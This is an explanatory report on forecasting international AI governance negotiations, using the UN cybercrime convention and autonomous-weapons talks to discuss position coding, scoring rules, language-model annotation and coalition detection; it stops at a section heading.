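# Forecasting international AI governance outcomes from negotiation transcripts and state submissions

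## What must a forecaster of a treaty predict, and from what records?

Negotiations over international agreements can last for years, and the governments involved produce many records, such as speeches, written proposals, successive drafts and votes. Historians and political scientists use these records to explain why a negotiation ended as it did. A forecaster has the harder task of predicting whether the governments will agree, and on what, using only the records available before the negotiation ends.

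AI is a fairly new subject for international talks, and few negotiations on it have finished, so most of the evidence on forecasting comes from other fields, above all climate and arms control. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade and took a decision on them in November 2026, but talks on civilian AI are at an earlier stage. The records of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, adopted in December 2024, are a good example of what a forecaster can use, because the treaty's subject is close to AI and many of the records are public.

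### From mandate to adopted text

A negotiation begins with a mandate, which is a decision to hold talks in a particular forum for a particular purpose. Russia and 17 co-sponsors proposed the mandate for the cybercrime talks, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has a vote, approved it in December 2019 as *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2019), by 79 votes to 60 with 33 abstentions. The resolution set up a committee open to all states, which began its substantive sessions in 2022.

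Sessions of this kind open with general statements. *Texts* (2023), Allan and Chasek's guide to the documents of environmental negotiations, describes these as speeches that set out priorities and that delegates nearly always read from a prepared page. Written submissions are more specific. Before the cybercrime committee's second session, its secretariat invited states to send in draft articles, which a United Nations compilation prints under each country's name. The committee's chair, Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki, then merged proposals and statements into a consolidated negotiating document, and in May 2023 into a single text, the United Nations' *Draft text of the convention* (2023). She explained in a covering note that she had tried to include whatever seemed acceptable to the largest number of delegations. A chair's draft is therefore a kind of forecast of what states will accept, made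 by someone who has heard more than any outsider.

Square brackets in a draft mark words to which at least one state objects. The May 2023 text brackets both options for the name of its subject, "[cybercrime]" and "[the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes]". Allan and Chasek report that most drafts no longer name the states behind each option, but this committee's drafting record is an exception. The September 2023 version of the United Nations' *Draft text of the convention* lists amendments with the names of the states that supported them. In Article 1, nine states, including Russia, asked to replace the verb "combat" with "detect, suppress, investigate, and prosecute", while more than forty wanted to keep it, and Venezuela is listed in both groups.

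The session meant to conclude the work opened in January 2024. The chair implied in her opening remarks that the text was close to consensus, but observers from the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC, 2024) noted that states' positions on the human rights articles suggested otherwise. After two weeks, the committee suspended the session without a treaty.

The committee met again from 29 July to 9 August 2024. The United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) describes the session. During the first week, states proposed amendments in the open meeting while vice-chairs ran informal consultations on the disputed articles. On 5 August the chair circulated her own proposals on the main open points, and on 7 August a final draft appeared in six languages. The next day Iran objected to several provisions,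 forced seven votes and lost them all. The committee then approved the treaty without a vote, and the General Assembly did the same on 24 December.

States can keep bargaining after they adopt a treaty. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that in January 2026 states failed to agree on rules of procedure for the convention's governing conference. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that a meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate an additional protocol.

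### Adoption, legal force, content and membership

"Will there be a treaty?" bundles together several questions, and a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the next.

A forecaster must predict whether a treaty text will be adopted and by what date. For example, the cybercrime committee did not adopt a text in February 2024 but did in August.

Legal force depends first on the kind of document. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, meaning those that formally consent to it under their own constitutional procedures. Declarations and most decisions of treaty conferences carry political weight but create no legal duty. Force also varies from clause to clause. Allan and Chasek advise readers to look at the verbs: "shall" creates the strongest obligation, while "should" and "encourage" express an expectation. Phrases such as "as appropriate" let a state decline to act later. The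 May 2023 draft of the cybercrime treaty provided that states "shall take steps" to avoid prosecuting children for sexual images they had made of themselves. The final text says "may take steps", as Walker and Oliveira (2024) point out in *The final call*, their account of the last session for GI-TOC. A forecaster who had predicted that the treaty would contain the exemption would have been right about the topic but would have missed that the exemption became optional.

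Content means the outcome on each disputed issue. Researchers commonly turn an issue into a scale, with no obligation at 0 and the strictest proposal at 100, and predict a point on it. Real outcomes do not always fall on that scale. Two disputes over the cybercrime treaty, for example, ended with wording from both sides, so a forecast that picked one side's wording would have been wrong. The first was over the treaty's name, which had two options in brackets. By February 2024 the United Nations' *Further revised draft text of the convention* bore the short title "United Nations Convention against Cybercrime", and one side seemed to have won. The title that states finally adopted keeps those words but adds a long subtitle about crimes committed "by means of information and communications technology systems". The second dispute was over the definition of a computer system. Walker and Oliveira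 note that delegates took the definition from the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's older cybercrime treaty, and attached it to the rival term, "information and communications technology system".

A forecaster must predict membership separately, because adopting a text does not commit any state to joining. States first sign a treaty, which signals intent, and later ratify it. The UN Convention against Cybercrime needs 40 parties to enter into force. In July 2026, the UN's treaty register (*Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*) listed 79 signatories and three parties. The Dutch government's Treaty Database (*United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*) adds 16 signatures by 25 September, for a total of 95.

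The 2019 vote on the mandate was a poor guide to those signatures. Of the 79 states that voted for the talks, 44 had signed (56 percent), compared with 28 of the 60 that voted against (47 percent). Britain, France, Germany and the United States all opposed the mandate, and all but the United States had signed. Iran signed on the first day, even though it had tried to strike out parts of the text in the final hours of the talks. States can sign until 31 December 2026, so the percentages may shift.

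Later votes can be more informative. Qatar sided with Iran in all four votes on the articles about child sexual abuse material and intimate images. When Qatar ratified in February 2026, it declared that it did not consider itself bound by those two articles or the one between them. States often join treaties with reservations like these, and a forecast of membership that ignores them will overstate what those states have agreed to.

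### Who can stop a text

The decision rule determines what it takes to adopt a text. Under consensus, which the talks on autonomous weapons use, a text passes unless a state formally objects, so the forecaster has to find the most reluctant state and work out what it would still accept. Under a majority rule, that state matters much less, and the forecaster looks mainly at the states whose votes would complete the majority. Sometimes a group of willing states writes a text and opens it for signature. Outsiders then have no veto and no duty to join, so some text is very likely, but it is uncertain whether the states that matter will sign it.

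The cybercrime committee's decision rule combined consensus with voting, and states fought over it before they negotiated any articles. Russia's draft resolution relied on the General Assembly's ordinary rules, under which, its delegate said, "no single delegation will be able to block the consensus". Brazil proposed requiring a two-thirds majority. Its amendment passed by 88 votes to 42, with 32 abstentions, according to the press summary in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Outlining Terms for Negotiating Cybercrime Treaty*. Switzerland called the amendment the best compromise between consensus and a simple majority. The final wording, in the UN General Assembly's *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2021), let the committee vote on substance only after the chair had informed it that every effort to reach consensus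 had been exhausted.

The 79 states that had voted for the mandate were 57 percent of those voting yes or no. That is a simple majority but well short of two-thirds, so they could not have adopted a treaty alone. This probably helps to explain why Russia got less than it wanted. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* recounts that Russia sought offences such as extremism and subversion, received a treaty on hacking and fraud, and now plans to ratify it with reservations. The two-thirds rule also constrained Iran, whose objections of 8 August 2024 could have blocked the text under strict consensus. The most successful of Iran's proposals failed by 51 votes to 94.

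### What each record leaves out

The UN makes verbatim records, which reproduce speeches in full, for General Assembly meetings such as the debate on the decision rule. Committees that draft treaties often have nothing comparable. The cybercrime committee's report on its last session lists who spoke, sometimes more than a hundred states in a row, but includes almost nothing of what they said. When a delegate asked about the speeches in which states explained their final positions, the chair answered that the report was procedural and would omit them, but that states could submit theirs for the website. The statements collected there are therefore a self-selected sample.

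Larger archives exist, but they are less directly related to the bargaining. UN Speeches' *United Nations General Debate Corpus* holds every member state's speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate since 1946. The speeches are useful for learning a government's general outlook, but they seldom discuss the wording of a particular article.

Submissions are the best source for what a state wants at the outset, but they are also bargaining moves, and a state that would settle for less has good reason not to say so. Allan and Chasek add that the call for submissions is itself a negotiated text and can shape how countries present their views. In speeches, developing countries routinely begin by supporting the statement of the Group of 77 and China, their main negotiating bloc, even when they don't agree with all of it, so software that counts such phrases will overestimate their unity.

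A reader can follow a clause from draft to draft if the drafts survive. Delegates often circulate them by email or on a closed network, and files that were online during a meeting tend to disappear later. Allan and Chasek warn that researchers generally see only the first public version and the last. The cybercrime talks are again well documented, since the United Nations' *Explanatory notes on the Updated draft text of the convention* (2024) describe the changes between two of the drafts.

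The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, an outside chronicle of environmental talks, has published daily summaries since 1992. Its writers usually have access to informal meetings as well as open ones, and much of the quantitative research on climate diplomacy relies on their work. But the summaries have systematic gaps. The writers generally name speakers in open meetings but often not in informal ones, and they may have to stay outside when the most contentious issues come up. Keyword counts can therefore understate the topics on which an agreement depends. Allan and Chasek suggest that a word's absence from the Bulletin may be a better sign of conflict than its presence, but they say nobody has tested this idea yet.

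Recorded votes are the cleanest data, because all states answer the same question at the same time, but states vote only when consensus fails or someone insists. Walker and Oliveira report that Iran was the only government to object to the final text of the cybercrime treaty during the session, apart from one vote in which the Democratic Republic of the Congo backed it. Yet in the votes on the last day, 51 states supported deleting a paragraph on child abuse material, and between 11 and 44 sided with Iran on its other six proposals. The committee approved the whole treaty at the same meeting without objection. If Iran had not demanded votes, the official record of that day would not have shown this opposition.

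A newer source is UN Transcripts, a public preview site that uses speech recognition to transcribe the UN's online meeting recordings. It covers the Security Council, the General Assembly, the Human Rights Council and other bodies. The software transcribes the original sound and the official interpretation separately, without machine translation, and a second model names the speakers where it can. According to the UN Transcripts guide for programmers, each meeting has a plain-text file and a structured data file, and users can search the speeches and link to the exact moment someone spoke. This saves a forecaster weeks of typing. Every transcript carries a notice that it is not an official record, and the site advises against citing it as authoritative. Names, abbreviations and document numbers often come out wrong, and in long meetings the software may fail to tell all the speakers apart.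 A speech attributed to the wrong country harms position coding, which turns statements into positions on an issue, more than a misspelt word does.

None of these sources covers the closed meetings where negotiators usually settle the hardest points. The UN's video service does not show those meetings, so the transcripts site cannot transcribe them. Allan and Chasek write that the final stage of a negotiation often happens in private and that drafts do not show last-minute trades, which researchers can reconstruct only by interviewing several participants. In the cybercrime talks, the chair's decisive package on human rights, scope, protocols and the title followed informal discussions, and Walker and Oliveira note that states then had very little time for final bargains. The public can read what went into those discussions and what came out, but the concessions that governments traded are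 mostly unknown.

### How to score a forecast

For positions on a scale the usual measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |f_i - o_i|$$

Here $f_i$ is the forecast on issue $i$, $o_i$ is the outcome, and $n$ is the number of issues. Suppose someone predicts 70, 40 and 90 on three issues and the outcomes are 50, 30 and 60. The errors are 20, 10 and 30, so the mean error is 20 points.

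Whether a mean error of 20 is good depends on how well a simple forecast would have done. Someone who guessed 50, the middle of the scale, for all three issues would have been off by 0, 20 and 10, a mean of 10. That is half the careful forecaster's error, and it requires no reading. Such a simple forecast is called a baseline, and a method that cannot beat it has no practical value, however much theory went into it. The midpoint is a strong baseline in diplomacy because so many disputes end in compromise. The accuracy of forecasts on past climate talks means little without this comparison.

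For events that either happen or do not, forecasters give probabilities and use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability $p_i$ and the result $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

A Brier score of zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. A forecaster who gave each of Iran's seven failed proposals a 20 percent chance would have scored (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 on every one, and so 0.04 overall. That is much better than 0.25 but worse than the baseline forecast "the chair's text stands," which would have scored zero.

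That baseline also shows why a forecast needs a date. Between the final draft of 7 August 2024 and its approval a day later, the only changes to the treaty text were a semicolon in the title and some wording in a footnote. Predicting "no change" on 7 August would have been almost perfectly accurate but useless. In May 2023, the name of the treaty's subject was still in brackets, so the same prediction would have left even the title undecided.

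## How are states' positions measured from what they say and write?

A forecast on an issue scale starts with a number between 0 and 100 for each state's position. Diplomats say that they "can support" a phrase or have "serious concerns" about it, and researchers have to convert these statements into numbers. They do this position coding by hand, with lists of words, with statistical models of word counts or, increasingly, with large language models. The newer methods are much cheaper, but all four are better at recording what a state asks for than what it would settle for, and a forecaster needs both when decisions are made by consensus.

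### Hand coding on an issue scale

Hand coding begins with a codebook, a set of written rules that tells readers which number to give to which kind of statement. Bailer and Weiler (2015), in *A Political Economy of Positions in Climate Change Negotiations*, wrote one to measure what governments wanted before the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009. One of their issues was how industrialised countries should pay for emission cuts in developing countries:

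| Code | Position on funding |
|---|---|
| 0 | Voluntary contributions only |
| 33 | Voluntary contributions plus sums that states agree among themselves |
| 66 | The same, plus negotiated contributions from market mechanisms |
| 85 | Compulsory payments of 0.1 to 0.5 percent of GDP |
| 90 | Compulsory payments of 0.5 to 1 percent |
| 95 | Compulsory payments of 1 to 2 percent |
| 100 | Compulsory payments above 2 percent |

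Three coders separately tried a draft of the codebook on 25 pages, revised the rules where their answers differed, and tested it on another 25. By then they agreed in more than 80 percent of cases. The full coding covered 43 official documents containing over 1,600 pages of proposals that states had submitted in the two years before the summit. When a state had made several submissions on an issue, Bailer and Weiler averaged the positions in them.

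The order of the steps on this scale is easy to defend, but the researchers chose the distances between them. A state that switches from market money to a small compulsory payment moves 19 points, while one that doubles its proposed payment from 0.75 to 1.5 percent of GDP moves five. A small error in a forecast score can therefore mean a large error in the amount of money. Averaging is also a problem for forecasters, because a state that began at 20 and later moved to 60 gets a score of 40, a position it may never have proposed. Its latest submission would probably be a better guide.

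To check their codes, Bailer and Weiler interviewed delegates from 56 countries about their positions. The correlation between codes and interviews, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.92 for emission targets and 0.69 for funding. The gap makes sense because targets are already percentages that a coder only has to copy, whereas the funding scale requires judgment.

### Dictionaries and grammatical rules

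In this field, a dictionary is a list of words that indicate a topic or an attitude. Software counts these words in a text, so anyone can easily repeat the analysis. Counting identifies topics fairly well but measures positions badly, because "we cannot support binding commitments" contains the same key words as "we support binding commitments".

One solution is to use a dictionary to find relevant passages and have a person judge them. The political scientist Federica Genovese did this for climate policy in more than 90 countries over two periods, 2001–2004 and 2008–2011. Her main sources were national communications, the technical reports that countries must file under the UN climate convention. She divided each report into sentences or short paragraphs and screened them for words connected with the issues under negotiation. She assigned a passage to an issue only if it really concerned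 that issue, and left the rest uncoded. She then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a common pattern behind many measurements, to summarise the positions along one main line of conflict. Because the reports are compulsory, the data have fewer selective gaps than voluntary submissions would, but a report on national policy is a less direct source of negotiating positions than a proposal for treaty text.

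Another solution is to analyze grammar. *Climate Negotiation Analysis*, by Ruiz Fabo, Plancq and Poibeau, describes software that extracts who supported or opposed what from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the daily chronicle of environmental talks. It turns sentences into triples such as Norway / preferred / legally binding commitments, and uses a list of verbs and nouns to classify expressions as support, opposition or neutral reporting. Special rules handle constructions that a simple word count would misclassify. If the Bulletin reports that China, "opposed by the EU", recommended something, the program records a recommendation by China and the opposite stance for the EU. To detect negation, it checks the two words before a verb for "not" and "lack". It also handles cases where the Bulletin calls a country "he" or "she" after its delegate.

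The researchers applied this to 255 issues of the Bulletin (about 35,000 sentences) and judged the results satisfactory when compared with sentences they had annotated by hand. The method depends on a regular style. The Bulletin has one because its writers deliberately use similar expressions for every country, but delegates' own speeches are much less regular.

### Wordscores and Wordfish

Statistical scaling drops the word list and lets the texts themselves show which words separate one side from the other. Laver, Benoit and Garry introduced Wordscores in 2003. The researcher picks reference texts whose positions are already known and gives each a number. The program scores every word by how often it occurs in each reference text, and then scores a new text by averaging its words:

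$$S_w = \sum_r \frac{F_{wr}}{\sum_{r'} F_{wr'}}\, A_r \qquad\qquad S_v = \sum_w F_{wv}\, S_w$$

Here $A_r$ is the position of reference text $r$, $F_{wr}$ is word $w$'s share of that text, $S_w$ is the word's score, $F_{wv}$ is the word's share of the scored words in the new text, and $S_v$ is the new text's score.

Suppose one reference text scores 0 (no obligations) and another scores 100 (strict obligations). "Shall" appears 8 times per thousand words in the strict text and 2 times in the other, so the word scores 100 × 8 / (8 + 2) = 80. "Appropriate" appears once per thousand words in the strict text and 4 times in the other, so it scores 20. A new submission that uses "shall" three times and "appropriate" once, with no other scored words, gets the average over those four words, (3 × 80 + 20) / 4 = 65.

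Both sides use most words, such as "the", equally, so those words score about 50. Raw scores therefore bunch in the middle, and researchers have to stretch them afterwards. The reference texts also have to resemble the new ones. If the reference texts are draft treaties and the new text is a speech, the scores will partly reflect the difference between legal and spoken English.

Slapin and Proksch's Wordfish (2008) needs no reference texts. It assumes that the number of times word $j$ appears in document $i$, written $y_{ij}$, follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts:

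$$y_{ij} \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda_{ij}), \qquad \lambda_{ij} = \exp(\alpha_i + \psi_j + \beta_j\,\omega_i)$$

The expected count of word $j$ in document $i$ is $\lambda_{ij}$. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for differences in document length, and $\psi_j$ for some words being more common in all documents. The document's position is $\omega_i$, and $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the word's use depends on that position. Only the counts are known at the start, so the program starts with initial positions, finds the word values that fit them best, uses those values to improve the positions, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

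If "binding" has a $\beta$ of 1, and two documents of equal length have positions of 0.7 and −0.7, the model predicts that the word will appear $e^{1.4}$, or about four, times as often in the first. The numbers have no natural unit, and the direction of the scale is arbitrary. A researcher has to look at the words with the largest $\beta$ values and decide what the scale measures. It may separate island states from forested ones, in which case the researcher can learn little from it about the treaty they want.

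Wordfish also needs all its texts in one language. When Genovese ran it on the national communications she had also coded by hand, she had to drop those in French and Spanish, which left 65 reports for the first period and 63 for the second. Russia and Ukraine filed their 2010 reports only in Russian, and she had no assistant who could read them, so she left both countries out of the later data altogether. Russia's omission matters for forecasting because it wanted the weakest emission targets of any country in Bailer and Weiler's data.

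Word counts are better suited to measuring states' broad outlooks than their positions in disputes over wording. *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov, 2017) used more than 7,300 speeches from the UN's annual General Debate to show that text analysis can place countries on general policy dimensions. But Wordscores and Wordfish can't distinguish "human judgment and control" from "control and human judgment", because the two phrases contain the same words, and states spent much of a session in 2026 arguing over which to use.

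### Annotation by language models

To code with a language model, a researcher gives it the codebook and one passage at a time, and asks for a code for each. The model can handle negation, unusual phrasing and several languages. Researchers have mainly tested whether it agrees with human coders.

Raw percentages of agreement can mislead. If only one speech in ten contains the thing in question, two coders who always answer "no" will agree every time. Researchers therefore often use Krippendorff's alpha:

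$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), all doctoral students, did 14 annotation tasks from published political science and gave 13 language models the same codebooks. On the seven tasks where the students agreed more, their average alpha (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 when compared with them. On the other seven, the students averaged 0.28 and those models scored 0.29 to 0.44. One task was to decide whether UN speeches treat climate change as a security matter. The students gave the same answer 87 percent of the time, but their alpha was 0.43 because few speeches did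 so, which makes agreement by chance likely.

Models and people struggled with the same texts. On the easier tasks, a model's agreement with one human averaged 0.89 when the other two humans agreed and 0.66 when they did not. On one hard task, the researchers rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and agreement among the humans rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also improved, although two small ones got worse. This suggests that working on the codebook may help more than spending the same time choosing a model. However, the human benchmark was fairly low because the three people had not trained on the tasks or discussed difficult cases, and a practised team would probably have agreed more.

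Results are more mixed for stance, the task closest to coding a diplomat's position. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labelled 40 statements as opposing, neutral or supporting. Their alpha was 0.558, and all four agreed on 37.5 percent of the statements. In 94 percent of comparisons, the model was at least as close to the consensus of three students as the fourth student was. In *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), two people labelling stance on the war in Ukraine reached a kappa (a measure similar to alpha) of 0.77, while the model's agreement with them was 0.62 and 0.58. The model was phi-4, a small model from 2024, so the gap may not be representative of current systems.

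Changes in vocabulary can also make models less reliable. *Temporal Robustness of Large Language Models for Thematic Classification* (Mumtaz, Abdul Rauf and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several models sorted a decade of General Assembly speeches into 12 policy areas. The best, DeepSeek R1, was right 77 percent of the time. The models did worst on overlapping categories such as governance and international cooperation, and their precision fell when the pandemic and the war in Ukraine changed how diplomats talked. Negotiators often coin new phrases, so a forecaster should check a model on the latest session as well as older ones.

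A model can rank parties accurately but still misjudge their positions on a scale. In *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, Corti and Siraj (2026) had three models score party manifestos from the 2024 European election, sentence by sentence. For the 25 parties also covered by an expert survey, the rank correlation with the survey was 0.82 on environmental protection and 0.86 on climate change. But the models placed the parties an average of 0.74 and 0.83 points too green on a five-point scale, or about 15 and 17 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Corti and Siraj think this is mainly because manifestos promise more than parties deliver. However, the three models overshot by different amounts on the same sentences, so part of the error comes from the models. An error of that size would matter little for identifying who is most reluctant, but it could ruin a forecast that uses the scores in a formula.

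Models can agree on a state's position and still be wrong. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) had nine models place Middle Eastern parties and politicians on political scales. Agreement between the models was high (alpha = 0.86), but Gara notes that models trained on much the same text may share the same mistakes. In a small pilot, having one model rescore the same parties from cited documents changed the scores more than switching to a different model did. A forecaster should therefore give the model a state's actual submission rather than rely on what the model learned about the state in training.

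Researchers and officials already use these methods on whole archives. *Climate Negotiation Dyadic Relations*, by Pang, Liu and colleagues, used a language model to extract 45,012 statements from three decades of Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports and sort them into five relations, including support, delay and opposition. The data record which country or bloc sided with which, and on what topic, but don't place them on an issue scale. NegotiateCOP, a tool for small delegations described in BMZ Digital's *Small delegations, big impact*, searches climate submissions for demands and "red lines". Red lines are close to what a forecaster needs when decisions require consensus, although states choose which ones to announce.

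### Human control in the 2024 autonomous-weapons debates

States discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The InterAgency Institute, a think tank, coded what they said there about human control in 2024. *Human Control Deadlocks on the GGE on LAWS* sets out the method and the data. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, paid for the work.

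The team used keywords to select statements from transcripts of all the 2024 discussions. Some keywords included the word "control", such as "human control" and "appropriate control". Others named the person or chain of command in charge, such as "human operator". A third group came from a Palestinian proposal about "nominal human input", and the rest were related terms such as "human oversight" and "human judgment". The team then cut every sentence that was not about human control.

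A second set of keywords sorted what remained by aspect, using a framework that Boulanin and colleagues published in 2020. It asks who has control (an operator, a commander or the command structure), over what (the choice of targets, the consequences or the whole system), when (at any stage from early research to the period after use) and how (through limits on use, the environment or the interface between human and machine). A coder read each passage and first decided whether it really addressed that aspect. If it did, the coder chose one of the other labels:

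| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4, support | The state wants to put this aspect of human control into practice |
| 3, direct use | The state's own suggestion depends on it |
| 2, willing to negotiate | The state has a reservation and offers a way around it |
| 1, caveat | The state has a reservation and offers no solution |
| 0, oppose | The state rejects it |
| 98, unclear | The passage does not reveal a position |
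| 99, other subject | The keyword matched, but the passage is about something else |

The last code is essential because the keywords include "use" and "attack", which occur in almost any speech about weapons. Keyword searches can also miss relevant passages. In a 2026 transcript, the transcription software used both "human judgment" and "human judgement" in a single speech by Norway, so an exact search for the first spelling would skip the second.

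The team hid the delegation, session, time and date from the coders so that expectations about a country would not affect the score. This precaution is sensible but incomplete, because delegates often name their own country mid-speech, as in "the United Kingdom supports". Corti and Siraj did not take it. They gave their models each party's name and told them to ignore it.

The InterAgency Institute's *Human control, bias and risk* (2025) reported deadlocks over bias, risks and how to put human control into practice. An earlier version, *Human control and risk* (2025), also covered risks that states had newly raised and their views on how to group them. The project aimed to inform delegations rather than to predict an outcome. Its scale has two weaknesses for forecasting. The method note does not report how many coders there were or how often they agreed. The scale also combines what a state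 wants with how flexible it is, so a 2 could describe a supporter with one practical concern or an opponent willing to make a deal.

### Coding the dispute over paragraph 36

By 2026 the GGE had a running draft, which delegates call the rolling text. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, noted in March that the group had agreed on the importance of human judgment and control but had struggled with how to word it. At the session that opened on 31 August, the chair suggested changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment" in paragraph 36.

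In the old phrase, "human" applies to both nouns, but in the new one it may apply only to "judgment". Israel argued that the old phrase could lead people to think a human must supervise the weapon continuously. Pakistan worried that the new one would suggest that a machine could control itself. The chair's draft added that human beings exercise such control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine that the use of the weapon will comply with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict).

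The speeches in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, are enough to code five states. Let 0 be the old word order and 100 the new one:

| State | Preferred order | What it said about the new order |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0 | Can support it, because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control |
| Panama | 0 | Can support the paragraph with an amendment from Ireland |
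| Canada | 0 | Could support it if the second part of the paragraph stays |
| United Kingdom | 100 | Supports it, and suggests adding a reference to "measures of control" |
| Israel | 100 | Supports it, but wants to rewrite the second part of the paragraph |

The middle column alone puts three states at 0 and two at 100. The average is 40 and the median is 0, both closer to the old wording. Yet none of the five states rejected the new wording, while Israel noted that it had objected to the old one. Under consensus, the new wording was therefore more likely to be adopted, at least among these five. A single number for each state misses this because it leaves out the reservation point. Greece prefers 0 but would accept 100. It is unclear how far Britain and Israel would move towards 0, since neither said in these speeches whether it could accept the old wording.

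The conditions states attach to their support matter as much as the number of supporters. Canada's support depended on keeping the second part of the paragraph, under which humans determine that an attack will comply with the law. Israel wanted to remove that determination. Panama wanted Ireland's amendment, but Israel had "serious concerns" about it. States had nearly settled the word order, but the disagreement had moved to the next sentence, where a coder tracking only the word order would miss it.

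Other speeches are harder to code. Norway had a "strong preference" for the old text but was willing to consider the new order as part of a package. Pakistan said it still preferred the old order, then said it was happy to consider a text Norway had just read out, which used the new order. A careful coder would record Pakistan's preference as 0 and its reservation point as uncertain.

### Do states say what they want?

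The main objection to this coding is that governments may overstate their positions when they bargain. A government that would accept 40 may ask for 80 in the hope of getting 60. Political scientists disagree about how serious this problem is. Bailer and Weiler recount that Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, known for his forecasting models, thinks it practically impossible to learn a negotiator's real opinion, while Christopher Achen thinks researchers can measure sincere positions.

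Bailer and Weiler mostly agree with Achen. Delegations to the climate talks had met many times before Copenhagen and knew one another's positions, and an extreme opening demand would have made a deal less likely. The positions also followed from national circumstances. Vulnerability to climate change, power and democracy were among the best predictors. Membership in international organisations, which they used to measure strategic motives, had no apparent influence.

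This evidence is weaker than it seems. Belonging to many organisations is a poor measure of whether a government exaggerates. National circumstances may also predict exaggeration, and Bailer and Weiler say that developing countries had a reason to overstate their demands, because industrialised countries would bear the cost. The correlation of 0.92 with the interviews shows that governments are consistent, but it doesn't establish that they are sincere, because a delegate who exaggerates in a submission can repeat the exaggeration to a researcher.

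Forecasters can tolerate exaggeration if it is consistent. If every state asks for 20 points more than it wants, the ranking of states stays the same, and forecasters who have learned the size of the gap from earlier rounds can subtract it. Corti and Siraj raise the same possibility for manifestos, but they have not yet tested whether the gap is stable enough to correct for.

Strategic misstatement distorts estimates of reservation points the most, since a negotiator has the most to lose by revealing one. Statements of flexibility help, but they are bargaining moves too. Norway told the GGE that the old phrase was "already a major concession", and it was willing to consider the new order only if the rest of the package kept the essence of human control. Actions are usually better evidence, but they tend to come after the forecast is due. Iran signed the cybercrime convention after failing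 to get parts of it deleted, which showed that it would accept text it had opposed.

### Errors, silence and group statements

Automatic transcripts add mistakes. In the September 2026 transcript, the software wrote "laws" for LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems), so Greece appears to demand that "the use of laws" remain subject to human control. A dictionary-based word counter would count this as a remark about legislation. The software also wrote "AHL" for "IHL" (international humanitarian law) and "ruling text" for "rolling text". A word counter can't correct such errors, though a person or a good language model often can from context.

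Problems caused by interpretation are harder to fix. When delegates speak in other languages, the English wording is the interpreter's, which matters when the dispute is about where an adjective goes. Spanish and French usually put "human" after the noun, so an interpreter cannot always reproduce the English ambiguity. For a clause like paragraph 36, a coder should check the original recording or the delegation's written statement.

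Many states say nothing about a given issue. Coding that silence as zero is a mistake, because zero on an issue scale is a position, often an extreme one, while a silent state's position is unknown. Gara keeps the two separate, as do Corti and Siraj. Models also differ in which sentences they classify as relevant. GPT-4o classified about 4 percent of the manifesto sentences in Corti and Siraj's study as on topic, compared with 23 percent for Claude and 25 percent for Gemini.

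Silence is especially hard to interpret when states decide by consensus. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) models a state that can support a proposal, veto it or stand aside. The state stands aside if it mildly likes the proposal but not enough to say so in public, or if it dislikes the proposal but would lose more than it gained by vetoing it, and the record looks the same in both cases.

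They show how to bound this uncertainty. Of $M$ adopted decisions, let $D$ be the number in which the record shows that some state stood aside, and $E$ the number in which it shows that every state that responded to the proposal actively supported it. The share of decisions in which some state stood aside must lie between $D/M$ and $1 - E/M$. With 50 decisions, 10 documented cases of standing aside and 15 of full support, the share could be anywhere from 20 to 70 percent. If the record shows only that the decisions passed, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

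Group statements can be used to fill in countries' missing positions, but they may not reflect what each country wants. When a country had made no submission of its own on an issue, Bailer and Weiler used its group's position, reasoning that a country that disagreed could have objected within the group or written separately. That is reasonable for large delegations, but a small one may lack the staff to write its own paper. Speakers who endorse the same group statement may also support different wording. The African Group had told the GGE that human judgment comes before control. Pakistan cited this as a reason to keep "judgment" first in paragraph 36, while Japan agreed with the statement but supported putting "control" first.

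## How are coalitions found in the record, and do they help prediction?

Official groups are a poor guide to which states will take the same side on a particular clause. Even their membership can be unclear. The Like-Minded Developing Countries, a coalition in the UN climate talks that includes China, India and Saudi Arabia, listed its members in only seven early submissions. In *National interests and coalition positions on climate change*, Castro (2020) pieced the membership together from submissions and meeting reports and counted 20 core members and eight peripheral ones. Other researchers have counted up to 41. Coalition detection avoids the problem by inferring groups from whom states support in debate, how similar their speeches are, which papers they sign together and how they vote. It describes alignments well, but there is much less evidence that it predicts agreements.

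### Records of who sides with whom

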